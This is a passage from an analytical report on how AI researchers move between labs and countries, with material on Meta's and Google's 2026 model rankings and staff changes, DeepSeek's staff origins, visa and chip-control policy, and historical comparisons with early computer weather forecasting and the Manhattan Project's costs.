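The new group's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026, three points behind OpenAI's best model on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Meta quickly released new versions. In early September, Muse Spark 1.3 ranked third, behind two Claude models, on another combined score, the Intelligence Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026).

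In October Meta released Muse Wonder and a stronger version, Muse Wonder Full. Alexandr Wang called them "true frontier models" in an interview with Fried (*Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). Lambert (*Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, 2026) ranked them behind only Claude Opus 5.5 on traditional benchmarks, and about level with GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon.

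Muse Wonder looks weaker on the current Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt the index on October 27, and 60% of the score now comes from tests with private questions or answers. The table combines its results with later ones from *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) and *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), both also by Artificial Analysis.

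| Model | Developer | Score on the rebuilt index |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 61 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 60 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 57 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 46 |
| Muse Wonder | Meta | 44 |

By mid-November, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 ranked above all of these. Muse Wonder scored 14 points below Claude Opus 5.5 and slightly below a model from Moonshot, which has far fewer chips than Meta. Muse Wonder Full may do better, but Meta may also be further behind than tests with public questions suggest.

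Even so, Meta improved a lot in little more than a year. Its compute grew too, which makes it hard to tell what caused the improvement. Its capital spending, much of it on data centers, rose from about $39 billion in 2024 to about $72 billion in 2025. It trained the Muse Wonder models at Prometheus, a roughly one-gigawatt data center.

The trouble with Llama 4 was mostly how Meta used the chips it already had, and the new staff and the reorganization are more likely than new chips to have fixed that. The new chips therefore probably explain only part of the recovery, though they may have mattered more for getting from a competent model to one near the frontier.

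If so, a company with enough money can buy much of the know-how it lacks for a small fraction of what it spends on chips. Fifty pay packages of $200 million, spread over four years, would cost $2.5 billion a year, or between 3 and 4% of Meta's capital spending in 2025. But Meta could buy this know-how only because other laboratories had already trained the researchers.

### Google's departures in 2026

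Google, by contrast, lost several senior researchers in 2026. In June, Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the Transformer and co-lead of Gemini, left for OpenAI. Within days, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, announced that he was going to Anthropic (Southern, 2026, *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*). On August 5, Jeff Dean, Oriol Vinyals, Quoc Le and Sanjay Ghemawat left to found a company called Discovery Loop. Dean and Vinyals had also led Gemini's technical work (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind shakeup*). The same day, Demis Hassabis gave up the daily running of Google DeepMind, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, its technology chief, took charge of Gemini 4.

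Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about 4% of its value that day, or $190 billion, according to the Chinese news site TMTPost's *谷歌AI大地震* (2026). Investors were also reacting to Hassabis's change of role and to what the departures might reveal about Gemini, so the loss doesn't measure the value of the four researchers alone.

Yet Gemini got better. On September 30, Google gave selected partners access to Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 53 on the version of the Intelligence Index then in use. That was level with GPT-6 Astra and up from 30 for Google's previous model of that class (Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026)). On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Argon scored 166 and the leaders 169. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe this in *The Epoch Brief* as the closest Google has come to the frontier since February. Google followed with Gemini 4 Carbon on October 28, which Kavukcuoglu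 (2026) introduced in *Gemini 4 Carbon* as Google's strongest model. Neon followed in November and ranked third.

Argon is weak evidence that Google didn't need the people it lost. It reached partners eight weeks after the August departures, too soon for a new team to have built it from scratch, and Shazeer, Dean and Vinyals probably shaped much of it before they left. Carbon and Neon are somewhat better evidence. They scored 10 and 11 points higher than Argon on the rebuilt index, and Google must have done at least some of the work on them after August. The next generation of Gemini will be a clearer test, because Google will have to plan it without those three researchers.

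The timing also suggests that Google's troubles helped cause the departures. In May, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said a major model would arrive in June. People expected Gemini 3.5 Pro, but it never came out. Mills (2026), in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, recalls a July report that poor morale at Google DeepMind was part of the reason. TMTPost reports that the model had missed internal coding targets. Both problems probably began before Shazeer and the others left.

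The effect of Shazeer's earlier move is also unclear. Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 in a deal that brought him back from Character.AI, a startup he had co-founded. Gemini 3 led several rankings when it came out in November 2025, but by the following summer Google was behind again. Rehiring one eminent researcher may have helped Google take the lead in those rankings, but it wasn't enough to keep Google ahead.

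It is too early to see what OpenAI and Anthropic gained from the June moves. Both were already ahead of Google, and Jumper said he would take a break before starting (Lacsina, in *The AI talent war just escalated*). A lead in the rankings after June would therefore not by itself show that the new arrivals had helped.

TMTPost also says that 10.8 people move from DeepMind to Anthropic for each one who goes the other way. It gives no source, though the venture capital firm SignalFire published a similar ratio for engineers in 2025. Part of any such imbalance comes from growth, because a company that is quickly adding staff hires from many places and has few long-serving employees who are ready to leave.

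### Companies founded by people who left

Researchers who leave a lab to found a company take their knowledge but not the lab's chips, so their companies help separate the effect of know-how from the effect of chips. Anthropic is the best example of what a strong team can do. Its founders left OpenAI and started the company in 2021. They included Tom Brown, the lead author of the GPT-3 paper, and Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who had helped discover scaling laws.

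Anthropic raised about $700 million in its first two years and had trained an early version of Claude by the summer of 2022. It released Claude in March 2023, on the same day that OpenAI released GPT-4, the stronger model. Amazon and Google then agreed to invest up to $6 billion in Anthropic, and a year after the first release, Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 on many standard benchmarks. So the founders got close to the frontier quickly with modest funding, but reached it only after they could pay for far more compute. When Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index in October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI shared the top five places.

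Later founders have found this harder. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. It raised about $3 billion in its first year and decided not to sell products while working toward superintelligence. By the end of 2025 it had released no model, so outsiders couldn't tell how good its research was. In November 2025, Sutskever argued that the compute gap was smaller than it looked, because big laboratories use many of their chips to serve customers. But Anthropic spent more on research compute in 2025 than Safe Superintelligence had raised to cover all its expenses.

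Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, launched Thinking Machines in February 2025 with a team drawn largely from OpenAI, and raised $2 billion. Its first product, Tinker, helped customers adapt other companies' open-weight models. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder, left for Meta in October 2025, and two other co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI in January 2026. Neither Thinking Machines nor Safe Superintelligence had a model among the top six on the October index.

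Two other companies have released models that outsiders can compare. Former DeepMind and Meta researchers founded Mistral in Paris in 2023. Mistral Large 4 scored 38 on the Intelligence Index in October 2026, about two weeks after Gemini 4 Argon scored 53. Two former DeepMind researchers founded Reflection in 2024 and raised $2 billion the next year. Lambert reports that when Reflection and Mistral announced their latest models in October 2026, Meta released the weights of a smarter model before either company could release its own.

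These companies probably trail partly because they have less compute, but they differ from Anthropic in other ways too. Anthropic started when far fewer companies competed for researchers and a frontier training run cost millions of dollars rather than hundreds of millions. Its team could learn on cheap models and grow as training costs rose. It may also have been an unusually good team. People remember Anthropic because it succeeded, but dozens of other startups also had talented founders.

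Discovery Loop shows how much even famous researchers depend on chips. Constantin reports that it had no staff or office when it launched, and TMTPost says Google agreed to provide it with compute for the first year. Alphabet also helped fund it, according to The Week's *Google* (2026). Google may therefore still benefit from some of what its former researchers learn.

### Studies of job moves between firms

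Studying thousands of moves at once reduces the influence of any one star researcher or lucky model. Wang, Feng and Sun used 460 million job records from 2010 to 2023 to trace AI workers moving among about 16,000 American companies. They asked whether a company became more productive when it hired from companies that had invested heavily in AI. They estimated a Cobb-Douglas production function (σ = 1) to separate the effect of this hiring from that of having more capital or staff.

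Wang and colleagues found that companies gained two to three times as much from hiring AI workers as from hiring other IT workers, after adjusting for the number of workers. Companies benefited when the new hires came from companies with few layers of management and a habit of quick experiments, and gained little otherwise. Wang and colleagues think such companies produce generalists, who learn how a whole project fits together and can use that knowledge elsewhere.

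This supports the idea that know-how moves with people, though what they bring depends on the organization that trained them. It may also help explain why laboratories recruit so heavily from one another. A researcher who has seen how data, training and testing fit together at OpenAI may be more useful to Meta than an equally clever one who has worked on only one of them.

Here too, cause and effect may be reversed, since successful companies may find it easier to hire good people. To address this, the researchers used differences in how strictly American states enforce non-compete agreements, which stop employees from joining a competitor. Ideally, enforcement affects productivity only by changing who can move. The results held up, which makes it more likely that hiring good people raises productivity.

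A second study, *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), measures each company's place in the whole network of job moves, using about 535 million employment records from 2010 to 2022. It gives each company a PageRank score, which is high if the company attracts workers from many companies, especially companies that themselves attract many workers. It then compares the scores with the companies' market values, including debt, a year later.

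AI hiring became more concentrated. The 10% of companies that hired the most AI workers took 56% of those who changed employers in 2010 and 73% in 2022. In the United States, a company that had hired twice as many AI workers as another could expect to attract slightly more than twice as many new ones. Outside AI, the ratio was slightly less than two.

However, only 73% of the most central American companies in AI hiring kept that position from one year to the next, compared with 91% in hiring for other kinds of work. A lead in talent seems less secure than the growing concentration suggests.

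A company whose PageRank score rose by one standard deviation was worth about 2.3% more the next year, even after Li and colleagues accounted for the size of its AI workforce. The effect is small, and investors may have been responding to something else that also attracted workers, such as a promising product.

Neither study is specifically about frontier laboratories. Li and colleagues count anyone whose job title or description contains certain AI terms, so Walmart and General Motors are among the ten most central American companies in their network. A retailer that hires a specialist to forecast demand may gain a lot from a skill that every frontier laboratory already has. The data also end before most of the moves relevant to this question.

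### Rules that slow or speed movement

Most leading American laboratories are in California, where courts have refused to enforce non-compete clauses since the nineteenth century, so an OpenAI researcher can resign on Friday and start at Anthropic on Monday. In 2024 the state extended the rule to agreements that employees signed elsewhere. Some economists and legal scholars credit the original rule with helping Silicon Valley overtake the Boston area in computing, since ideas spread faster when engineers can change jobs freely. This also makes it harder for any one company to keep a lead.

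Britain is stricter about job moves. Its courts will enforce a non-compete clause if it is reasonable in length and scope. Senior staff also often have notice periods of several months, during which employers can pay them to stay at home (known as garden leave). In 2025 Business Insider reported that Google DeepMind had used non-competes of six months for some British staff and a year for some senior ones.

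Rivals often copy an advance within months, so by the end of a year-long waiting period, much of what a researcher knew about specific methods may be public or obsolete. The researcher's skill and judgment should last much longer. A waiting period therefore protects a laboratory's current secrets better than it stops a rival from getting a good researcher. It may also make people less willing to join the laboratory.

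California does protect trade secrets, such as code, data and unpublished results. In 2018 Uber gave Waymo, Google's self-driving-car sister company, about $245 million in shares to settle a lawsuit. Waymo had accused an engineer of downloading about 14,000 files before he left for a startup that Uber then bought. In August 2025 xAI sued an engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI, alleging that he had copied confidential files, and a month later it sued OpenAI too.

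These suits work best against people who take documents. An employer can't prevent researchers from using their general skill, and Californian courts won't block a new job just because someone might reveal a secret there. The law therefore restricts the transfer of explicit knowledge much more than that of tacit knowledge. The hardest cases involve knowledge between the two, as when a researcher remembers that a certain design failed at large scale and quietly steers a new employer away from it. The failed result may legally be a trade secret, but the old employer would struggle to prove that anyone had used it.

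A company can also hire most of a team at once. In March 2024 Microsoft agreed to pay the startup Inflection about $650 million, mostly to license its models, and hired two of its founders and most of its staff. Google made a similar deal with Character.AI that August. Such deals can bring over people who already work well together, and may face less scrutiny from competition authorities than buying the whole company would. Britain's regulator still treated the Inflection deal as a merger, but let it go ahead.

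The results have been mixed. Microsoft's first large model from the new group, MAI-1-preview, entered a popular ranking in thirteenth place in August 2025, 17 months after the deal. Microsoft had chips and an experienced team, but its contract with OpenAI had limited what it could build on its own. Google kept Shazeer for less than two years.

These deals are also evidence that talent isn't enough to build frontier models. Inflection and Character.AI had well-known researchers, and both stopped trying to build such models after the deals. Character.AI's new head said training them had become too expensive for a startup. Both companies' teams apparently preferred to work for companies that could supply the chips.

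### Researchers' bargaining power

Researchers who can easily leave have influence over their employers. In November 2023, for example, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days. If the employees had left, OpenAI would still have had its model weights and compute contracts, but almost nobody to use them. Employees also had money at stake, since the crisis threatened a planned sale of their shares.

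More recently, researchers have used this power to influence policy. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026), an Axios article, reports that the best researchers are in "extraordinarily short supply" and can challenge executives in public. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a political group that some researchers had criticized. Employees say they also helped persuade the company to work with state lawmakers on regulation instead of resisting it. An OpenAI investor told Axios that AI companies have to prioritize safety and accept regulation to keep their top researchers.

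Anthropic has faced similar pressure. Its researchers complicated an attempt to reach a deal with the Pentagon. When Jacob Coxon resigned and publicly attacked the company's safety practices, several of his remaining colleagues endorsed his concerns. More than 1,000 people, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a petition for "pacing the frontier".

Scarcity is only part of the explanation. OpenAI says its policy depends on what it sees in its own technology, and Curi notes that executives were also responding to safety incidents and a political backlash, so they might have changed course anyway. But an employer has more reason to listen to people it can't replace, especially when a nearby rival would quickly hire them.

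On October 1, 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. The company said they had broken the "deep level of trust" it needs to keep its systems safe.

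## How much does the movement of researchers between countries matter?

A researcher who moves from California to Beijing brings what they know to China, while one who leaves OpenAI for Anthropic keeps it in the United States. Most of the evidence concerns these two countries, which employ about three quarters of the researchers in the newest count.

### Where leading researchers train and work

Nobody has a list of the world's best AI researchers, so studies usually look instead at people with papers at NeurIPS, a yearly AI conference that accepts about a quarter of the papers it receives. MacroPolo, a think tank that has since closed, traced where authors at the 2019 conference had studied and where they worked. It used the country of a person's first degree as a rough guide to where they came from. MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* describes the sample for its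 second round, which covered 867 authors from 186 papers at the 2022 conference.

Two newer counts cover the 2025 conference. The Economist applied MacroPolo's method to 600 papers by almost 4,000 authors. *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, which the Carnegie Endowment published in September 2026, has a larger count. It covered 10,280 researchers, according to *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国* (2026), ifeng.com's Chinese summary of an article by Ma.

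| Conference and source | First degree in China | Work in China | Work in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, MacroPolo | 29% | 11% | 59% |
| 2022, MacroPolo | nearly half | 28% | 42% |
| 2025, The Economist | 51% | 37% | 32% |
| 2025, Ma and Yang | nearly 60% | 41% | 34% |

The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* gives Ma and Yang's own figures for 2022 as 27% in China and 46% in the United States, slightly different from MacroPolo's. By either set of figures, China overtook the United States within three years. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that Peking and Tsinghua universities now top the ranking of institutions where these researchers work, while Oxford and ETH Zurich have dropped out of the top group.

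People at American institutions had more author credits in 2025 than in 2022 (someone with three papers gets three credits), so the falling American share doesn't mean that researchers are leaving in large numbers. The conference accepted about twice as many papers in 2025 as in 2022, and the average paper had more authors. Applying the shares in MacroPolo's and The Economist's samples to all the accepted papers gives an American total of roughly 5,000 credits in 2022 and 11,000 in 2025. China's total rose from about 3,500 to 13,000.

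China did this mainly by keeping its own graduates. Among researchers with a first degree from China, 37% worked there in 2019, 57% in 2022 and 69% in 2025. If nearly 60% of all the researchers have a Chinese first degree and 69% of those work in China, they make up about 41% of the total. The share of all researchers working in China is also 41%, so almost everyone doing this research there must have taken their first degree there. China attracts very few foreigners. In 2025, about 30 Chinese researchers were working on AI in the United States for each person who had gone the other way, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026).

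The United States depends heavily on people from China. They made up 27% of the authors at American institutions in 2019, 38% in 2022 and about 35% in 2025, when they were as numerous as authors with American first degrees. The Economist also found that 15% of 483 contributors to GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese institution, though the 483 included marketing and design staff. According to a leaked list, half of the first researchers at Meta's superintelligence group were from China.

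These counts are a poor guide to who can build a frontier model. As The Economist points out, Chinese academics often need conference papers to win promotion, while many of the best American researchers work at secretive companies that publish little. Someone who keeps OpenAI's largest training runs from crashing may never publish at NeurIPS. In 2022, far more of the top 2% or so of researchers still worked in the United States than in any other country, according to MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023).

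Still, the counts do measure the pool that laboratories hire from. China's pool is now the larger of the two, yet its best models remain some months behind. This suggests that a shortage of trained researchers isn't what holds Chinese laboratories back, and that a lack of chips and frontier experience is the likelier cause.

### How many Chinese researchers leave the United States

Through 2018, nine out of ten Chinese nationals who finished an AI doctorate in the United States stayed for at least five years, according to *A U.S. Secret Weapon in A.I.* from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University.

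Relations between the two countries then got much worse. Washington restricted student visas and prosecuted a series of Chinese researchers, though many of the cases collapsed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% said they felt racially profiled by the US government. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) checked whether this had driven people out. MacroPolo's 2019 sample of 675 authors included 100 people from China at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones, and three were elsewhere.

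That is a loss of a little over 2% a year. With only 100 people, the true share who stayed could plausibly be from 79 to 92%, but even 79% would mean that most stayed. Surveys of people's intentions can give a very different impression. RIETI's *China in Transition* cites a March 2025 survey by the journal *Nature* in which about 75% of more than 1,600 researchers in the United States said they were considering leaving.

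The ten who went to China were unusually influential. Two founded companies, two took senior jobs at large technology companies, and five became professors at leading universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and started Moonshot in 2023. So a country can keep 87% of its foreign researchers and still lose someone who later founds one of the main competitors to its own companies.

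More recent graduates may also behave differently. The Economist found that 12% of Chinese authors with graduate degrees from abroad had returned to China in 2019, and 28% in 2025. This is compatible with the 87% figure because The Economist also counted people who studied in countries other than the United States and people who went home as soon as they graduated, while Sheehan and Zhuang followed people who already had a place at an American institution. Sheehan and Zhuang think the larger change is that more of China's best students never come to the United States.

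### DeepSeek's staff

DeepSeek is the best test of whether a country needs returning migrants to build models near the frontier. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, a study from Stanford's Hoover Institution, Zegart and Johnston (2025) counted 223 authors on the company's first five papers. They found affiliations for 201 of them in OpenAlex, a public catalog of research that records the institutions on each person's publications.

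Of those 201 authors, 111 (55%) had only ever been at Chinese institutions. Another 49 (24%) had spent time at an American institution, 31 of them for just one year. The remaining 41 had been somewhere else outside China. Zegart and Johnston conclude that China can now train world-class AI researchers largely on its own. They also argue that American universities train people who then take their skills home, and that export controls and spending on compute can't solve this problem by themselves.

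In June 2026 the Hoover Institution published an update by the same two researchers, which added the papers on DeepSeek's V3.2 and V4 and brought the number of authors to 356. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Depending on how many of the other 85 had also done so, the share of all 356 could be anywhere from 41% to 65%.

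The catalog probably contains many mistakes, because it can merge people with the same name. The American institutions in the 2025 study include Boston Children's Hospital, the drug companies Pfizer and Amgen, and a maker of fuel cells. The average author has 61 publications, which is a lot for a team reputed to be young. The study also lists DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, among those who moved back and forth between China and the United States, although according to press profiles he has studied and worked only in China.

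Mistakes like these give foreign affiliations to people who never left, so the true share of homegrown staff may well be higher than 55%. But the catalog also misses any study or job abroad that didn't lead to a publication, which inflates the share. And not all the authors are researchers, since about a quarter of the 197 people on the V3 paper worked in data annotation, business or compliance.

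The Economist's check of a smaller group, the core contributors to R1, is more convincing. It found that none of them had a degree from outside China. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* describes the whole DeepSeek team as educated in China, which is more than the evidence supports.

Zegart and Johnston's argument about American universities is weaker. In the 2026 update, 70% of the DeepSeek authors who had moved between countries ended up in China, and Zegart and Johnston take this as a sign that the United States fails to keep the people it trains. But they sampled only people who wrote papers for DeepSeek, a company in China, which leaves out most Chinese researchers who stayed in the United States. Sheehan and Zhuang started with people in the United States, which is the right way to measure how many leave, and found that most had stayed.

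DeepSeek got close to the frontier with few returning migrants, and perhaps with none in its core group. Moonshot, whose founder had studied in Pittsburgh, got about as far. So a returning expert may help, but doesn't seem essential.

DeepSeek still relied on American work, including the Transformer, the example of OpenAI's o1, and Nvidia's chips. It also used Meta's Llama for some of the small models it distilled from R1.

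The chips may also have helped DeepSeek develop know-how. High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, had acquired about 10,000 Nvidia A100s before the United States restricted their sale in 2022, so its engineers could learn to run a large cluster through practice. DeepSeek apparently managed without anyone from OpenAI, whereas cyclotron builders in the 1930s often needed someone from Berkeley. One reason may be that code and papers explain more about training a model than papers did about building a cyclotron. Another may be that a team with enough chips can run thousands of experiments and develop its own judgment.

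Some of DeepSeek's staff may also have learned from an American company without leaving China. Microsoft has run a research laboratory in Beijing since 1998. Kaiming He and his colleagues there developed a network design called ResNet. According to ifeng.com, *Nature* found that the ResNet paper is the most cited of this century. Daya Guo, a core contributor to R1, did his doctorate in a joint program between the laboratory and a Chinese university. An author who trained with Microsoft in this way can still count as entirely homegrown in the Hoover data.

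### Pay, visas and travel

Pay is still higher in the United States, where junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Epoch AI's Anson Ho guesses that this is partly why most Chinese researchers who go to the United States stay there.

China's government is trying to narrow the gap with its Qiming Plan, which offers researchers from abroad salaries of more than 700,000 yuan, generous grants and help with housing, according to The Economist. But Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at DeepSeek already earn 700,000 to 1.4m yuan a year, so the plan's salary alone is unlikely to attract someone whom a frontier laboratory wants to hire, though it may matter more to academics. Researchers who had recently returned to China told The Economist that the job market, interesting work and being near their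 families outweighed the long hours.

China has also made it easier for foreigners to come. In October 2025 it introduced the K visa for young people in science and technology, who don't need a job offer to apply. The counts of foreign researchers in China don't yet show much effect, though it is early to expect one.

The United States has moved in the other direction. In September 2025, President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new petitions for the H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers. The fee is minor for a frontier laboratory, since Anthropic spends more than that on its average employee each month, but prohibitive for a university hiring a postdoctoral researcher at $65,000 a year. The government later said that the fee generally doesn't apply to people who switch from a student visa without leaving the country. A laboratory can therefore usually hire a foreign graduate of Stanford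 without paying the fee, but has to pay it for someone who applies from Beijing.

Limits on students could do more damage, because most Chinese researchers in the United States first came to study. A 2020 order bars Chinese graduate students with ties to institutions that Washington links to China's military. In May 2025 the State Department said it would "aggressively revoke" Chinese students' visas, including those of people in critical fields. Three months later, Trump said the country would welcome 600,000 Chinese students. Applicants have to plan five or six years around such statements. Universities have also become more cautious. The Economist reports that Purdue withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it to document researchers' ties to Chinese institutions. Ma wants the government to repeal the 2020 order because he thinks American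 progress in AI depends on these students.

China seems to be making it harder for its AI experts to leave. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid traveling to the United States. In March, The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. Both reports relied on unnamed sources. If the reports are right, Chinese officials believe that these experts know things that DeepSeek's papers don't reveal. Officials may also worry that the experts could be recruited, arrested or pressured abroad.

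US and Chinese restrictions probably affect famous researchers least. In *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), an extract from a report by the broadcaster CNA, a Singapore-based analyst named Li expects top researchers, founders and executives to keep moving between the two countries, while students and mid-career engineers find it harder. "What stops moving is the tacit layer," Li says. Papers and model weights would still be shared, but fewer people would learn by working alongside foreign colleagues.

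### Weather forecasting after the Second World War

Governments competed over machines and experts in a similar way in the 1950s, when they began using computers to forecast the weather. Computers of the time were barely fast enough. In the first successful test, in 1950, a team using the American computer ENIAC needed about 24 hours to calculate a 24-hour forecast. *The First Compute Arms Race* (Yang, 2025) describes how five countries developed computer forecasting after that test.

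In 1954 Sweden became the first country to make such forecasts in real time, a year ahead of the United States. Yang credits much of this to Carl-Gustaf Rossby, a Swedish-born meteorologist who had run departments at MIT and the University of Chicago. He returned to Stockholm after the war, when the Swedish government helped create a chair for him. He invited former colleagues to join him as visiting fellows, started a journal, and persuaded the Swedish air force to pay for computer time after the national weather service turned him down. He brought contacts and influence as well as knowledge of meteorology.

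Japan had good researchers but few computers. A group at Tokyo University began publishing on numerical weather forecasting in 1950, and one of its members spent two years at Princeton with the team behind the ENIAC forecast. But money was so short that many of the graduate students worked as tutors, and the group had to use a slow machine built from electromechanical relays. Almost a dozen of the students emigrated to American universities, where there were more jobs and better computers.

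Access to computers also largely determined when forecasting could begin. Sweden, the United States, Japan and Canada each started regular computer forecasts in the year their forecasters first had a suitable machine. Britain, the exception, bought its first computer for forecasting in 1959 but didn't begin until 1965, after a new director overruled staff who wanted more time. Its researchers had chosen a model that their slow computer couldn't easily handle, and the head of the program doubted that he would enjoy a profession run by machines.

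Rossby's move shows that one person can change where a field grows, but he arrived when Sweden was willing to pay for one of the world's fastest computers. The Japanese students moved to where the computers and jobs already were. The comparison with AI is loose, because the whole field of weather forecasting then depended on a few dozen people. A frontier laboratory now employs thousands, so one migrant is less likely to have that much influence.

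### Controls on people and controls on chips

A government that wants to slow a rival can restrict chips, people or both, but the two kinds of control work at very different speeds. *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline* (Hsiao, 2026) reports the Hoover update's argument that visa curbs or export controls alone can no longer close America's talent gap with China.

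Chip controls can work faster because laboratories need so many more chips each year. If two laboratories start with equal compute and one triples its compute annually while the other can't add any, the second has a third as much after one year and a ninth after two. But the controls have gaps. Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with the American rules of October 2022, and the United States didn't ban its sale to China until a year later, which gave DeepSeek time to buy the chips it needed for V3. Chinese companies can also smuggle chips, rent them abroad or buy domestic ones.

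Visa limits take effect much more slowly. If new arrivals from China stopped and the Chinese researchers already in the United States kept leaving at about 2% a year, about 90% of them would still be there after five years. The main loss would be the people who never came. A student who can't start a doctorate in 2026 would probably have finished it in 2031 or 2032. Limits on leaving a country work sooner, since confiscating a passport can stop a move the same day, but they can't undo what the person has already published or told others.

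Both kinds of control can backfire. In 1948, the US State Department signaled that it would tightly restrict computer exports. Sweden had planned to buy American machines but instead built its own, with a design heavily influenced by the one at Princeton. That computer made the 1954 forecasts. American companies regained the Swedish market only in the 1960s, when Washington relaxed its controls and IBM outcompeted local manufacturers. Controls on AI chips likewise give Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei and other domestic suppliers. But China will probably need much longer than Sweden did to replace American hardware, because a small national team could build a leading computer in the early 1950s, while advanced chips today depend on equipment from a handful of companies in several countries.

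Controls on people have backfired more badly. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. In 1950 the US government accused him of being a communist and took away his security clearance. Officials kept him from leaving the country for five years, hoping his technical knowledge would go out of date, and then let him go to China. He went on to lead the Chinese missile program. His knowledge of particular rockets may have been out of date by then, but he could still organize and teach others.

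China's travel limits could also deter the people it wants to attract. A researcher in California who is thinking of returning has to consider whether a job at DeepSeek would mean handing over their passport.

For the United States, restricting people is riskier than restricting chips. If Nvidia can't sell a chip to a Chinese company, it can usually sell it to someone else, often an American laboratory. But a Chinese researcher whom the United States turns away will probably work in China. The two policies can also work against each other. Chip controls should make American laboratories more attractive to ambitious researchers, just as better computers attracted the Japanese meteorologists, but visa limits stop some of those researchers from coming. The share of Chinese-educated NeurIPS authors who work in China kept rising in the three years after the chip controls began, so any such attraction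 has so far been too weak to reverse the trend.

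## What was scarce in the Manhattan Project?

The Manhattan Project, an American program with British and Canadian help, built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945. Like frontier AI, it needed a costly material, large facilities and rare experts. But it kept these mostly at separate sites with separate accounts, so it's easier to see what each cost and what delayed the work than it is in an AI laboratory.

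Most of the money went on fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, gives these costs to the end of 1945:

| Part of the project | Purpose | Millions of 1945 dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Enriching uranium | 1,188 | 63% |
| Hanford, Washington | Making plutonium | 390 | 21% |
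| Special materials | Uranium, graphite and other supplies | 103 | 5% |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico | Designing the bombs | 74 | 4% |
| Other research and development | Mostly university laboratories | 70 | 4% |
| Government overhead | Administration | 37 | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | A backup for Hanford's reactors | 27 | 1% |
| Total | | 1,890 | |

### Why the material cost so much

Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind the project needed. It is chemically identical to the rest, so the plants at Oak Ridge had to use the tiny difference in weight between the atoms to separate it. Each pass through the equipment separated them only slightly, so the plants had to repeat the process many times. Oak Ridge used about 1% of the country's electricity, according to Wellerstein's *The Manhattan Project*.

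In 1942 nobody knew which method of enriching uranium would work on a large scale, so the project built a huge plant for each of the two best candidates. These plants, K-25 and Y-12, took 52% of the budget. Engineers later added a smaller plant that used a third method, and ran all three in series. After the war K-25 could do the job alone, and most of Y-12's separation units shut down. The project therefore spent part of its budget because it didn't know what would work, and AI laboratories use most of their research compute for the same reason.

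Hanford's reactors turned some of the common kind of uranium into plutonium. Chemical plants then extracted it, largely by remote control because the fuel was dangerously radioactive. A ton of uranium yielded only 225 grams of plutonium.

Both sites started slowly. According to the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?*, there wasn't enough uranium and plutonium until mid-1945. By then the scientists trusted their design for the uranium bomb, but Dennis notes that they couldn't have had enough uranium for a second one before January 1946. For that bomb, at least, material was the bottleneck at the end, and more designers would not have produced another one sooner.

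Money was much less of a problem. Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research, told President Roosevelt in 1942 that the bomb would cost $400 million. It cost about five times as much (Wellerstein 2013, *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*), and secrecy kept most of Congress from asking why. In 1944 the Army spent an average of $2.5 million a day on the project, so every six days it spent as much as the government had spent on fission research from 1939 to 1941.

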